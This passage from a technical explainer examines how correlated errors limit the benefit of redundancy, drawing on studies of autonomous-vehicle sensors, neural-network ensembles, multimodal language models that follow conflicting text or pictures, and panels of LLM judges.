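where q is the probability that network B gives to A's wrong answer. If B gives it 10 per cent, the penalty is about 0.1, and if B gives it 90 per cent, the penalty is 2.3. The same applies with A and B exchanged. A weight, λ, sets how much this penalty counts compared with the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. B can also escape it by choosing a different wrong answer, so the method discourages matching mistakes more directly than simultaneous ones.

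With λ at 200, the correlation on letters fell below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91 per cent to roughly 72. The loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of lower correlation. Even if their errors were independent, two networks that are each wrong on 28 per cent of letters would both be wrong on 7.8 per cent, which is more than before the penalty.

A mild penalty, with a λ of about 7.5, did better. The correlation was around 0.5, and the pair's joint accuracy rose by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5 per cent. The paper defines joint accuracy both as the share of letters that at least one network gets right and as the accuracy after adding the two networks' scores. The 93.5 per cent fits the first definition, since both networks misread the other 6.5 per cent.

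The distinction matters because "at least one network is right" is not by itself a usable decision rule. If five networks read a letter as O, Q, C, D and G, one of them may well be right, but the system still has to choose. A pedestrian detector can brake when any network fires, but Gottschalk and colleagues warn that the extra false alarms could make this impractical. They also trained five networks together on the letters:

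| | Trained separately | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| At least one network right | 96% | 97% | 93% |
| At least three right | 92% | 90% | 64% |
| All five right | 85% | 76% | 30% |

The moderate penalty helped only in the first of these three accuracy rows. For a majority vote, separate training was better. If five independent networks were each right 91 per cent of the time, the majority would be right for about 99 per cent of letters. (The paper gives 96 per cent, which doesn't match its own formula.) With λ at 100, the networks' accuracies also varied widely, from 39 to 91 per cent.

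### Five views of a digit

Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by rotating three-dimensional versions of handwritten digits to five angles and flattening each view into a picture. They trained each of five networks on one angle only. Without the penalty, single networks were right 70 to 81 per cent of the time, and the average error correlation was about 0.25.

| | Measured | Predicted if independent |
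|---|---|---|
| At least one network right | 97% | nearly 100% |
| At least three right | 81% | 90% |
| At least four right | 63% | 63% |
| All five right | 38% | 24% |

A majority vote would therefore fail on 19 per cent of digits, nearly twice the predicted rate. Correlation also made it more common for all five networks to be right, because their errors fell on fewer digits.

Adding views helped much more than adding networks that used the same picture. When the researchers added up the networks' scores, accuracy rose from 70 per cent with the first view to 88 per cent with all five, well above the best single view. With the letters, going from one network to five raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. The penalty for shared mistakes gave no further benefit with the digits.

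These views only stand in for physically different sensors, and the paper says that its findings don't apply directly to camera, lidar and radar. A badly formed digit is badly formed in every view, whereas a pedestrian in dark clothing at night may be hard for a camera to detect but easy for a radar. Real sensors' errors could therefore be less correlated than those of the five views. They could also be more correlated, since the experiment includes nothing like a snowstorm, which can impair several sensors at once. Errors on a quarter of all digits may also differ from the rare errors of a mature detector.

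### What makes several sensors fail

The number of sensors is a poor guide to which failures will coincide. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers. It adds that a car may keep a capability overall but lose it in one region around the vehicle. For example, a car with lidar at the front but only cameras at the sides has no backup if a side camera fails.

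*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews published work on camera, lidar and radar faults and sorts them by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and combined faults. It counts bad weather as a fault even though the sensor isn't broken. The review doesn't measure correlations between faults, but it helps identify where they could come from.

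Redundancy works best against hardware faults. A lidar's laser weakens with age, a camera's pixels die and a radar's amplifier loses power, but these faults have no obvious reason to occur together. However, the sensors may all share a power supply, and strong light from a lidar can permanently damage a camera's pixels.

Redundancy helps less against environmental faults. Possenti and colleagues write that independence holds reasonably well for isolated conditions, such as low sun that blinds the camera but not the radar. But they also list rain, airborne dust and mud as affecting all three sensor types. Water or dirt on the radar's cover, for example, weakens its signal. Having several networks read one sensor does not help with such faults. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) reports simulations in which condensation and ice on a camera severely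 affected every object detector, although most tolerated scratches and dirt.

### Faults that leave each sensor looking healthy

Calibration measures where each sensor sits on the car and which way it points. If vibration then turns the camera by one degree, its picture stays sharp, but a pedestrian 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres to one side. The lidar still detects the pedestrian in the right place. Software that combines detections only when their positions match may treat the two detections as separate objects, each seen by only one sensor. A vote that requires two sensors to agree could then reject both, even though both sensors detected the pedestrian.

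Possenti and colleagues point out that giving the better-looking sensor more weight doesn't solve this, because neither looks bad. The car needs a separate check that compares the sensors' alignment. Even that check could miss a knock to a roof rack that carries both the camera and the lidar. The two sensors would turn together and still match, like the frozen vanes, but both would give the wrong direction relative to the car.

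Possenti and colleagues use "software faults" to mean errors inside the sensor's own electronics, before the data reaches any neural network. For example, a camera might keep sending its last good frame. The frame would pass an image quality check because it is well lit and in focus, but it no longer shows the current state of the road. Their simulation software also delays camera and lidar frames by up to 0.8 seconds. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 24 metres in that time.

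Comparing sensors may reveal that one of them is late, but it won't reveal that a shared clock has put the wrong time on all the data, because every timestamp is off by the same amount. Checking the order and age of the frames can catch some of these faults, but only if the check doesn't rely on the faulty clock.

Combined faults involve two causes at once. A crack in a lens lets in moisture, which condenses and scatters light. When heat slightly bends the housing of a radar near reflective surfaces, ghost objects appear and disappear as the temperature changes. The resulting data may look like an ordinary cluttered scene, so a detector designed for single faults could miss the problem. Possenti and colleagues derived these cases by combining known single faults, and they give no evidence of how often the combinations occur on the road.

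The simulation software has 94 fault routines, but it treats each sensor's data separately and applies at most one routine to a frame. A researcher studying a storm that hits all three sensors would have to coordinate the faults across them. The severity levels also haven't been calibrated against real damaged sensors, so the software can show how sensitive a system is to a fault but not how often the system will fail.

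### Causes in training

Two sensors with nothing physical in common may still feed networks that learned the same mistake. Suppose the people who label a set of driving scenes never mark a person sitting on the ground as a pedestrian. A camera network and a lidar network trained on those labels will both learn to ignore seated people. If the test scenes follow the same labelling rule, both networks will be scored as correct, and the measured correlation will not include their shared error.

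Using one sensor to label another's data could create a similar link. Lidar measures distance directly, so it is an attractive source of labels for camera images. But dark, absorbent materials may reflect too little laser light for the lidar to detect. If the lidar regularly misses people in dark coats, the camera network will train on images that label those people as empty road. It will learn to miss them too, even though the camera may have recorded them clearly. Random gaps in the labels would do less harm, because the network would see many similar people labelled correctly.

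Training a model on both sensors together can also make it depend on one of them, which loses redundancy that the sensors could provide. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports tests of models trained on camera and lidar data. When the lidar data was completely missing, no model performed adequately, even though the cameras were still working. Blank camera images caused a much smaller decline. Adding cameras to such a model may improve its accuracy, but it gives little protection if the lidar fails.

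A third link is a shared pretrained network. Developers often take a large network that has already learned general patterns and adapt it to their task, and two channels adapted from the same network may inherit the same weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from outside driving. When a version of Meta's Llama that accepts images and a related text-only version both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. The image version was built on a text model, which may explain the agreement. A system that used the two as separate channels would have very little protection when both were wrong.

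### Language models that agree on wrong answers

Models with less obvious connections also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Helm and HuggingFace. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Unlike ρ, this measure identifies matching errors, like those of the frozen vanes.

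| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because a good multiple-choice question has at least one plausible wrong answer, which independent models could both choose. Whatever the reason for the agreement, a system that accepts an answer when two models agree would, on these figures, accept a wrong answer in about half the cases where both were wrong.

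More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. On Helm, the study's statistical model estimates this agreement at about 60 per cent for two average models from different companies, and about 74 per cent when both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy. A shared developer added only about two percentage points. On HuggingFace, by contrast, a shared developer added about seven points, a shared architecture eight, and the same increase in both models' accuracy five.

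The link between accuracy and shared errors would suggest that models will not become more independent as they improve, but part of it may come from mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing an error, and such cases make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors than of a poor one's. The leaderboards also predate the current generation of models.

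A buyer may be unable to tell which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

The researchers found a similar pattern in a task without fixed answers. Twenty models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and the models' differences from a human rating correlated at about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers subtracted the same human rating from each model's rating, so any quirk in the human's judgement appears as an error in all of them.

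Shared mistakes also distort tests in which one model marks another's answers. Suppose a judge model is wrong on ten questions out of a hundred, and a weaker model is wrong on those ten and ten more. If both give the same wrong answer on six of the ten they share, the judge marks those six as correct and reports a score of 86 instead of 80. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges regularly overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Gottschalk and colleagues mention a proposal for driving that carries the same risk, in which strong networks supply the missing labels for test data. They suggest comparing the results with those from a smaller set that has true labels, which could reveal some of the shared errors.

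### Real cameras, lidars and radars

For a driverless car, the most important number is the correlation between its sensors' errors on real roads. A limited literature search found no published measurement of this correlation for camera, lidar and radar, although some may exist, and carmakers may have unreleased figures. The arguments for redundancy described earlier mostly rely on the assumption that errors are independent, though Werling and colleagues include a separate analysis of dependent performance in their framework for BMW.

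Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a German paper by researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Audi, state that errors in different sensors are correlated and that measuring this across radar, camera and lidar is not a fully solved problem. They expect the dependence to be weak between sensors that use different physics, which is plausible, but "weak" covers a very wide range. In their example, a car with three sensors and a 2-out-of-3 vote is allowed to miss something dangerous only once in a billion hours. If the sensors are independent, each can fail about once in 670 hours and the car still meets that target. With a correlation of 0.01, each can fail only about once in 30 million hours under their formula.

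Joint misses are hard to detect from a car's records. If only one sensor misses a pedestrian, an engineer can find the disagreement, but if both do, the records show an empty road. Finding out what was really there takes a better sensor or a person checking the recordings. Possenti and colleagues mention a study that used radar as the fault-free reference for camera and lidar, but this method can't detect a failure that the radar shares.

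The speech-recognition tests described in the previous section allow a rough estimate for two channels that do use different physics. Treating the shares of words missing from the sound transcripts (13.7 per cent), the lip-reading transcripts (24.6 per cent) and both (4.5 per cent) as failure rates gives

ρ = (0.045 − 0.137 × 0.246) / √(0.137 × 0.863 × 0.246 × 0.754) ≈ 0.08

This is much lower than the 0.25 for five views of a digit or the 0.57 to 0.74 for two networks with the same kind of picture. That supports the view that physical differences between channels matter. It is still about ninety times the 0.0009 that Mobileye's two subsystems would need to meet Weast's target in the earlier example. The researchers also disturbed the sound and the video separately, whereas on the road the same fog reaches both the camera and the lidar.

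## How multimodal language models use text, images and sound

An omni-modal language model accepts text, images and sound, but a single network does most of the processing for all three, so they are not necessarily independent channels. Someone who wants to know whether two medicines are safe to take together could type the names, photograph the boxes or read the names aloud. If the model learned the wrong answer in training, it will probably give that answer in all three cases, even if the photograph is clear.

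A rough calculation shows how much this limits the benefit of extra inputs. Suppose the model lacks the knowledge to answer 5 per cent of questions, and each input is unreadable 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With one input, the model fails on 6.9 per cent of questions. With the same question given as text, image and sound, it still fails on about 5 per cent, even if it always uses a readable input when there is one. The error correlation ρ between any two inputs is about 0.71, as high as for the two letter-reading networks trained on the same pictures.

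### The same questions as text and as pictures

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models the same questions as typed text and as pictures of that text. The effect of the format varied widely. On school maths problems, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, answered 94 per cent correctly from typed text and 31 per cent from pictures, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about equally well with both. With real documents, models sometimes did better with images. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 52 per cent of questions about scientific papers from typed text and 77 per cent from images of the pages.

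Sun and colleagues sorted 4,195 wrong answers by type. Calculation mistakes made up 11.1 per cent of the errors on typed questions and 16.7 per cent of those on pictures. The share of answers in the wrong format rose from 5.9 to 8.0 per cent. The shares for faulty factual recall and faulty reasoning barely changed.

The extra calculation mistakes seem to happen because the models skip their working. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 618 characters per answer when the question was typed, but only 32 when it was a picture. Misreading the text was a smaller problem. InternVL3-8B, another small model, solved 43 per cent of the maths problems from pictures, but 88 per cent when it first copied out the text and then answered its own transcript as a typed question.

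A model recalls facts and chooses a line of reasoning after it has read the question, in the network that all its inputs share, so a fault there can cause errors whether the question is text or an image. If the model hasn't learned a chemical's boiling point, showing it the question as an image won't supply the answer. Asking in both forms could reveal some arithmetic slips, because those depend on the form, but it would do little about missing knowledge.

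These figures support that explanation but don't measure the correlation. They are shares of the errors, and the models usually made more errors with pictures, so the number of factual mistakes can rise while their share stays constant. The figures also don't show whether the models got the same questions wrong in both forms. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.2 got 18.8 per cent wrong when they were typed and 19.9 per cent wrong when they were pictures. If those errors were independent, it would get 3.7 per cent of the questions wrong in both forms. The published accuracies are compatible with any overlap from zero to 18.8 per cent.

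### Damaged but readable inputs

In practice, inputs are more often degraded than missing. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, tested the effect of degraded inputs with SCEval, a set of 273 multiple-choice questions that each come with a picture or video and a soundtrack. At four levels of severity, they dropped or shuffled words, added noise to pictures or covered parts of them, and muted or cut out sections of sound. The correct answers stayed the same, and annotators removed pictures and recordings that had become impossible to interpret.

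Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly when it had the text, picture and sound. Its accuracy fell to 78 per cent without the sound, 71 per cent without the picture, and 41 per cent with only the text, where guessing would give about 25 per cent. The inputs are therefore more complementary than redundant, since removing either the sound or the picture lowered accuracy and removing both lowered it much further. This is partly because the researchers chose questions meant to draw on at least two inputs.

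Heavy visual noise reduced accuracy by an average of 11.6 percentage points for the six proprietary models and 11.3 points for the eight open ones. The proprietary models scored much higher on clean inputs, 80 per cent compared with 69, but this did not make them more resistant to the noise. All six are versions of Gemini, so they may not represent other companies' models. Individual models varied widely, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus losing 3.3 points and Baichuan-Omni-1.5 losing 15.7.

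Dropping 70 per cent of the words or shuffling them did about as much harm as the noise, while blurring the picture or lowering its resolution did little. On questions that still had a defensible answer, the most harmful kind of picture damage lowered the models' scores by 11 points and the human annotators' by about 2, so most of the information was evidently still in the damaged pictures.

Kang and colleagues also damaged two inputs at once. Under heavy visual noise, all 14 models did worse with 30 per cent of the words missing than with 70 per cent missing, by an average of 2 points. One possible explanation is that models rely on lightly damaged text because it still looks usable, but rely more on the picture when the text is badly damaged. Kang and colleagues say that their data can't establish the cause.

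The effect is also fragile, as it reversed in the four models tested in more detail once part of the sound was muted as well. Those four models also scored 1.8 to 5.2 points higher with 70 per cent of the words missing and heavy visual noise than with the same share missing and a clean picture. Noise shouldn't make a picture more useful, so the single and combined tests may not be fully comparable. An unexplained discrepancy of that size makes a 2-point effect hard to trust.

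### Is a damaged input worse than none?

A designer should have the system discard a damaged input if it does more harm than a missing one. Kang and colleagues report that damaged text was on average 4.3 points better than no text, but damaged pictures were 1.9 points worse than no picture and damaged sound was 2.7 points worse than silence.

The other results support the claim about sound reasonably well. For 12 of the 14 models, at least one of the two ways of removing 70 per cent of the soundtrack lowered accuracy below the score for complete silence. The results fit the claim about pictures poorly. Heavy noise was the most harmful visual damage on average, yet nine of the 14 models scored higher with it than with no picture, which suggests that discarding noisy pictures would usually lower accuracy. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, for example, scored 70.4 per cent with the noisy picture and 58.1 per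 cent with no picture.

Annotators rejected about a fifth of the damaged pictures and recordings overall as uninterpretable, which affects some results much more than others. At the highest severity, they rejected 83 per cent of the partly covered pictures and 56 per cent of the muted recordings, but only 2.4 per cent of the noisy pictures. The examples that remained after heavy covering or muting were probably the easier ones, so those tests understate the harm. The noise results are much less affected.

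Damaged inputs also made the models' stated confidence less useful. Across the four models tested in detail, 17 per cent of wrong answers were labelled "high" confidence when the inputs were clean, compared with 32 per cent when all three inputs were damaged. A user who sees only one answer and its confidence label would often get no warning that the inputs were damaged.

### Inputs that contradict each other

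An input can also be clear but wrong. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) built a test called MMA-Bench from 658 short YouTube clips in which a visible object makes the sound, such as a ringing church bell. They made a second version of each clip with a soundtrack from a different category, so the video of the bell might play with the sound of barking. For every clip, they asked a model what the video showed and, separately, what the sound was.

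A model's answers about a clip's picture and its sound can't always serve as checks on each other. With the original soundtracks, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 95 per cent of the picture questions and 59 per cent of the sound questions correctly. With the soundtracks swapped, it still got 94 per cent of the picture questions right but only 4 per cent of the sound questions, about what guessing would produce. It had apparently been naming sounds from the picture. On an ordinary clip its two answers would agree, but its answer about the sound would add almost no evidence.

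Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model, was right about the sound in 47 per cent of the original clips and in 54 per cent when the researchers replaced the soundtrack with silence. A model should abstain when a clip is silent. The high score came from guessing what a visible object would sound like. Such guesses can help identify the object, but they mislead anyone who wants to know what the microphone recorded.

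False captions disrupted Qwen2.5-Omni-7B more than the swapped soundtracks did. When Chen and colleagues put a short false caption before the question, such as "vehicle" for a clip with no vehicle in it, the model's accuracy fell from 77 to 38 per cent on questions about the picture and from 47 to 12 per cent on questions about the sound. The other three models they tested also did worse, and they concluded that such models rely too heavily on text.

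Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, reached a different conclusion in a study of 13 models. They first found questions to which a model gave the same answer five times in a row. They then supplied a passage that contradicted the answer, either as typed text or as a picture of the same words, and counted how often the model adopted the passage's answer. Their measure of preference is

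G = 100 × (I − T) / (I + T)

where I is how often the model follows the picture and T how often it follows the typed version. A positive G means that the picture is more persuasive. Nine of the 13 models had a positive G on each of two datasets, though mostly by small margins. The largest was 42.9, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one dataset, which means it followed the picture two and a half times as often as the typed text.

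When Lee and colleagues gave a model both forms at once, with the typed passage supporting one answer and the picture another, any stable preference disappeared. Eight of the 13 models on one dataset, and six on the other, switched which form they favoured when the order was reversed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, mostly followed whichever form came second. It followed the text about five times as often as the picture when the picture came first, and the picture almost seven times as often when the text came first.

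Even the way software prepares the picture can matter. Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B pictures resized and divided in the style of LLaVA, a model family that tends to favour text. Qwen's G on one dataset fell from about 10 to −37, close to LLaVA's value, with no change to its weights.

### Why the studies disagree

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Modality Preference* that the balance also depends on how strong the evidence is. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B pictures with text that contradicted them, then blurred the pictures in steps.

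| Picture | Correct from the picture alone | With conflicting text: answer matches picture | With conflicting text: answer matches text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 47% | 42% |
| Slight blur | 84% | 40% | 49% |
| Moderate blur | 77% | 14% | 74% |
| Heavy blur | 65% | 3% | 85% |

With heavy blur, the model could still answer 65 per cent of the questions from the picture alone, but it almost never gave the picture's answer when conflicting text was present. A large swing towards the text can be rational, because if one source is usually better than another, always choosing it is more accurate than choosing it in proportion to its quality. But the text looked stronger here because it was easy to read, and false text can be just as easy to read. The blurring experiment covered only one model, so the size of the swing may differ in others.

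The three studies differ in what they count as an image and in what they ask about it.

| Study | What conflicts | What the question is about | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A short false caption and a video clip | What the clip shows or sounds like | The caption greatly reduces accuracy |
| Lee and colleagues | A typed passage and a picture of another passage | Facts about the world | The favoured form often changes with the order |
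| Pan and colleagues | A text and a picture that contradicts it | Something both the picture and the text can answer | The text takes over as the picture gets worse |

In the study of 13 models, both inputs consist of words, so a preference for the picture there doesn't contradict a tendency to believe words over scenes. A caption that names the answer may be so influential because the model doesn't have to recognise anything to use it. Order may also contribute, since MMA-Bench put the false caption directly before the question. If the clip came earlier in the prompt, the caption had the advantage of being the later input.

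Which input a model follows also depends on the model and the test. On one set of conflicting pictures and texts, Pan and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B followed the picture 93 per cent of the time, while its predecessor Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the text 93 per cent of the time. On another set, both followed the text more often. A safety rule should therefore assume that a model may follow either input, rather than that models rely too much on text. Developers have to test the particular model with the same kinds of input, in the same order, as it will receive in use.

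### Training models to use the right input

To remedy the skipped working, Sun and colleagues collected a model's own worked solutions to typed questions, kept those with correct answers, and trained the model to produce the same solutions from pictures of the questions. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the maths problems in picture form rose from 31 to 93 per cent, almost equal to its score on typed ones. Training only on maths also raised InternVL3-8B's score on a general knowledge test in picture form from 34 to 68 per cent.

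This makes pictures a much better input, but probably not one more independent of text. The training examples come from the same model's answers to typed text, so flawed patterns of reasoning in those answers could carry over to pictures, much as a camera network trained on lidar labels can inherit the lidar's blind spots. Filtering out wrong solutions removes some of these patterns but can't add information the model lacked.

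Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer questions about a clip's sound or picture even when the other contradicted it. They used 1,207 matching clips and ten versions of each with mismatched sound and picture. On test clips with swapped soundtracks, the model's accuracy on sound questions rose from 25 to 80 per cent, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25 per cent. The model also largely stopped inferring sounds from the picture when clips were silent. This lowered its score on silent clips from 54 to 16 per cent, which is an improvement if the task is to report what is audible.

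The training contained no false captions, yet it raised accuracy on picture questions with a false caption from 38 to 92 per cent. Accuracy on sound questions rose only from 12 to 29 per cent, so a caption could still override the sound. On a separate test of whether a picture and a soundtrack match, the model scored 49.6 per cent both before and after training, which is about chance. It had learned to answer from the requested input but not to report that the two inputs disagreed, which may be the more important ability for a safety system.

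Lee and colleagues had less success reducing the imbalance. Telling the models to consider text and picture together reduced it in Qwen2.5-VL-7B but increased it in GPT-5.4, whose G rose from 2 to 71 in one of the two orders. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples of conflict reduced its G from 74 to 52 when the text came first, but hardly changed it when the picture came first. Two other methods mostly shifted the model towards text.

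Even a G of zero would not guarantee correct answers. In the tests with two conflicting passages, both passages were false, and the correct answer was the one the model already knew. A model that followed each passage half the time would be perfectly balanced but never answer correctly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that balance isn't enough, and found that their fine-tuned model followed misleading pictures less often while still using reliable ones.

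### Choosing which input to trust

Another remedy adjusts the model while it runs, without changing its training. Pan and colleagues looked at attention heads, small parts of the network that control how much each position draws on the others. Out of more than a thousand, they identified 30 that strongly affect whether the answer follows the picture or the text. On the same test as the blurring experiment, shifting these heads towards the picture raised the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers that matched the picture from 47 to 80 per cent. Shifting them towards the text made 87 per cent of the answers match the text.

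However, someone has to specify which input to trust, and knowing that is usually the hard part. If they already know, they can remove the other input. With the picture alone, accuracy on this test was 85 per cent, higher than the steered model's. Pan and colleagues concede that removing an input is a strong alternative, but point out that it discards useful information when the inputs agree. Accuracy was 94.5 per cent when the model also had text that matched the picture.

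They therefore also tried a version that first compares the model's answers from each input alone and steers strongly only when the two differ. This recovers separate judgements that can disagree, which early fusion normally hides. It would detect a false caption or a misleading photograph, but not a false belief that makes the model give the same wrong answer from both inputs.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, separated the judgements more simply. A model first describes the picture without seeing the accompanying text. It then receives the description, the text and the question, with instructions to favour a confident description over text that contradicts it. They tested this on 499 odd pictures, each paired with a false sentence describing what common sense would suggest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

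| Model | Picture and text together | Two steps, text visible throughout | Two steps, text hidden at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8 | 64.5 | 68.0 |

Working in two steps accounts for about 56 points of GPT-5.1's improvement, and hiding the text adds about 20 points. Hiding the text adds less for most of the other models and makes Kimi-K2.5 perform worse. Qwen3-Instruct performs best when given everything together.

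The benefit also depended on which model wrote the false text. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the sentences for the main test. When Lai and Huang had GPT-4o write new ones for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 already got 68 per cent right with picture and text together, and the two-step method raised this to 85 per cent. The method lowered the accuracy of the three other models in this test by 4 to 16 points. A rule that favours the picture suits a test in which the text is false, but it could do harm if the picture were doctored and the text true.

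Describing the picture first is still a reasonable precaution where the picture should be the main evidence and a developer has checked that this step helps the model in use. However, the description isn't an independent check, because the same network writes it and makes the final decision, and in the second step the network no longer has the picture. Even with no accompanying text, GPT-5.1 answered only 26 per cent of the questions about the odd pictures correctly, which suggests that learned patterns of what is normal can override what the picture shows. Using a different model for one of the steps would help only where the two models don't make the same mistake.

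## Whether agreement between channels justifies confidence

When two channels give the same answer, a system has reason to be more confident than if it had only one of them. How much more depends on how often they share mistakes. Suppose two channels each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time, yes and no are equally likely, and neither channel errs more on one than on the other. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the channels agree 82 per cent of the time, and the shared answer is right with probability

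0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 98.8%

If the error correlation ρ is 0.5, the extra term in the earlier formula, ρp(1 − p), is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045. It raises the chance that both channels are wrong from 0.01 to 0.055, and the chance that both are right from 0.81 to 0.855. The shared answer is then right with probability

0.855 / (0.855 + 0.055) = 94.0%

| Error correlation ρ | Channels agree | Shared answer is right |
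|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 83.8% | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 86.5% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 100% | 90.0% |

A system that assumes independence reports 98.8 per cent confidence whenever the channels agree. If ρ is 0.5, it is wrong on 6.0 per cent of those answers instead of the expected 1.2 per cent. It also reports that confidence more often, because correlated channels agree more often.

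In this example, the second channel is useful because disagreement between the channels marks some answers as doubtful. It doesn't raise overall accuracy. When two equally good channels disagree, the system can do no better than pick one, so it is right on 90 per cent of all questions whatever the correlation. If errors are independent, the second channel disagrees with nine out of ten of the first channel's mistakes, but with ρ at 0.5 it disagrees with fewer than half.

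The result also depends on yes and no being equally likely at the start. A channel that is right nine times in ten multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by nine, so two independent channels that agree turn even odds into 81 to 1. But if only one stretch of road in a thousand has a pedestrian on it, the odds start at 1 to 999. When two independent channels both report a pedestrian, the odds rise to 81 to 999, so they are right only 7.5 per cent of the time.

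Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more than two possible answers, provided that wrong answers are spread across the options. If there are four options and each channel picks its wrong answers at random, independent channels that agree are right 99.6 per cent of the time. Language models, however, often choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

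Larger panels have the same problem. By the earlier formula for averaging equally noisy channels, k of them are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this to nine language models that judge the same items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51. The formula is only approximate for votes. It makes the two channels with ρ at 0.5 worth 1.33 independent ones, while the exact odds make them worth about 1.25.

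### Evidence counted twice

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two different newspapers that relied on the same news agency report would give him somewhat more evidence, but less than two independent reports would.

A caption generated from a photograph can match a program's identification of the object without making that identification more likely to be right. Suppose a program identifies the object correctly 90 per cent of the time and writes its answer into a caption, with a slip in 5 per cent of captions whether the answer is right or wrong. When the caption matches the answer, the answer is still right 90 per cent of the time, the same as if there were no caption.

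Suppose two programs separately read the same photograph to answer a yes-or-no question. The photograph points to the wrong answer one time in 20, and each program independently misreads it one time in 18. Each program is right 90 per cent of the time, and when they agree, their answer is right 94.7 per cent of the time. Adding more programs can't raise this above 95 per cent, because one time in 20 they would all be reading a misleading photograph.

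A derived input can also make a model less accurate. *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, its own caption along with each picture. The model's accuracy on a test of visual mistakes fell from 61.2 to 51.3 per cent, even though it could have obtained everything in the caption from the picture. Similarly, in *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a test of models that process spoken Persian, word-recognition errors in transcripts carried through into the answers.

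Keeping the original alongside the derived version is still useful because the original can correct errors in it. *Reading Between the Waves* (2026) describes software that divides videos into topics. When 38 per cent of the words in a transcript were wrong, a text-only version of the software lost 12.8 points on a 100-point accuracy scale, while a version that also used the audio lost 5.8. The audio contained pauses and other cues missing from the transcript. But agreement between a transcript and its recording provides little independent confirmation, because the transcript was made from that recording.

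Strong language models can discount repeated evidence correctly if they are told how strongly it is correlated. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six written reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65 per cent of the time, and the prompt stated the correlation between reports from the same source. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three independent reports if they are uncorrelated, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and one if they are copies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol used almost exactly the right weights at 0.3 and 0.6. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three copies as 2.9 independent reports, while GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight at 0.3 and 0.6. Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, which may explain part of the difference.

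A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Opus and Sol followed this instruction almost perfectly, but it made their answers worse when a source's reports were independent, because they discarded good evidence. The instruction improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies and worsened them when the reports were independent.

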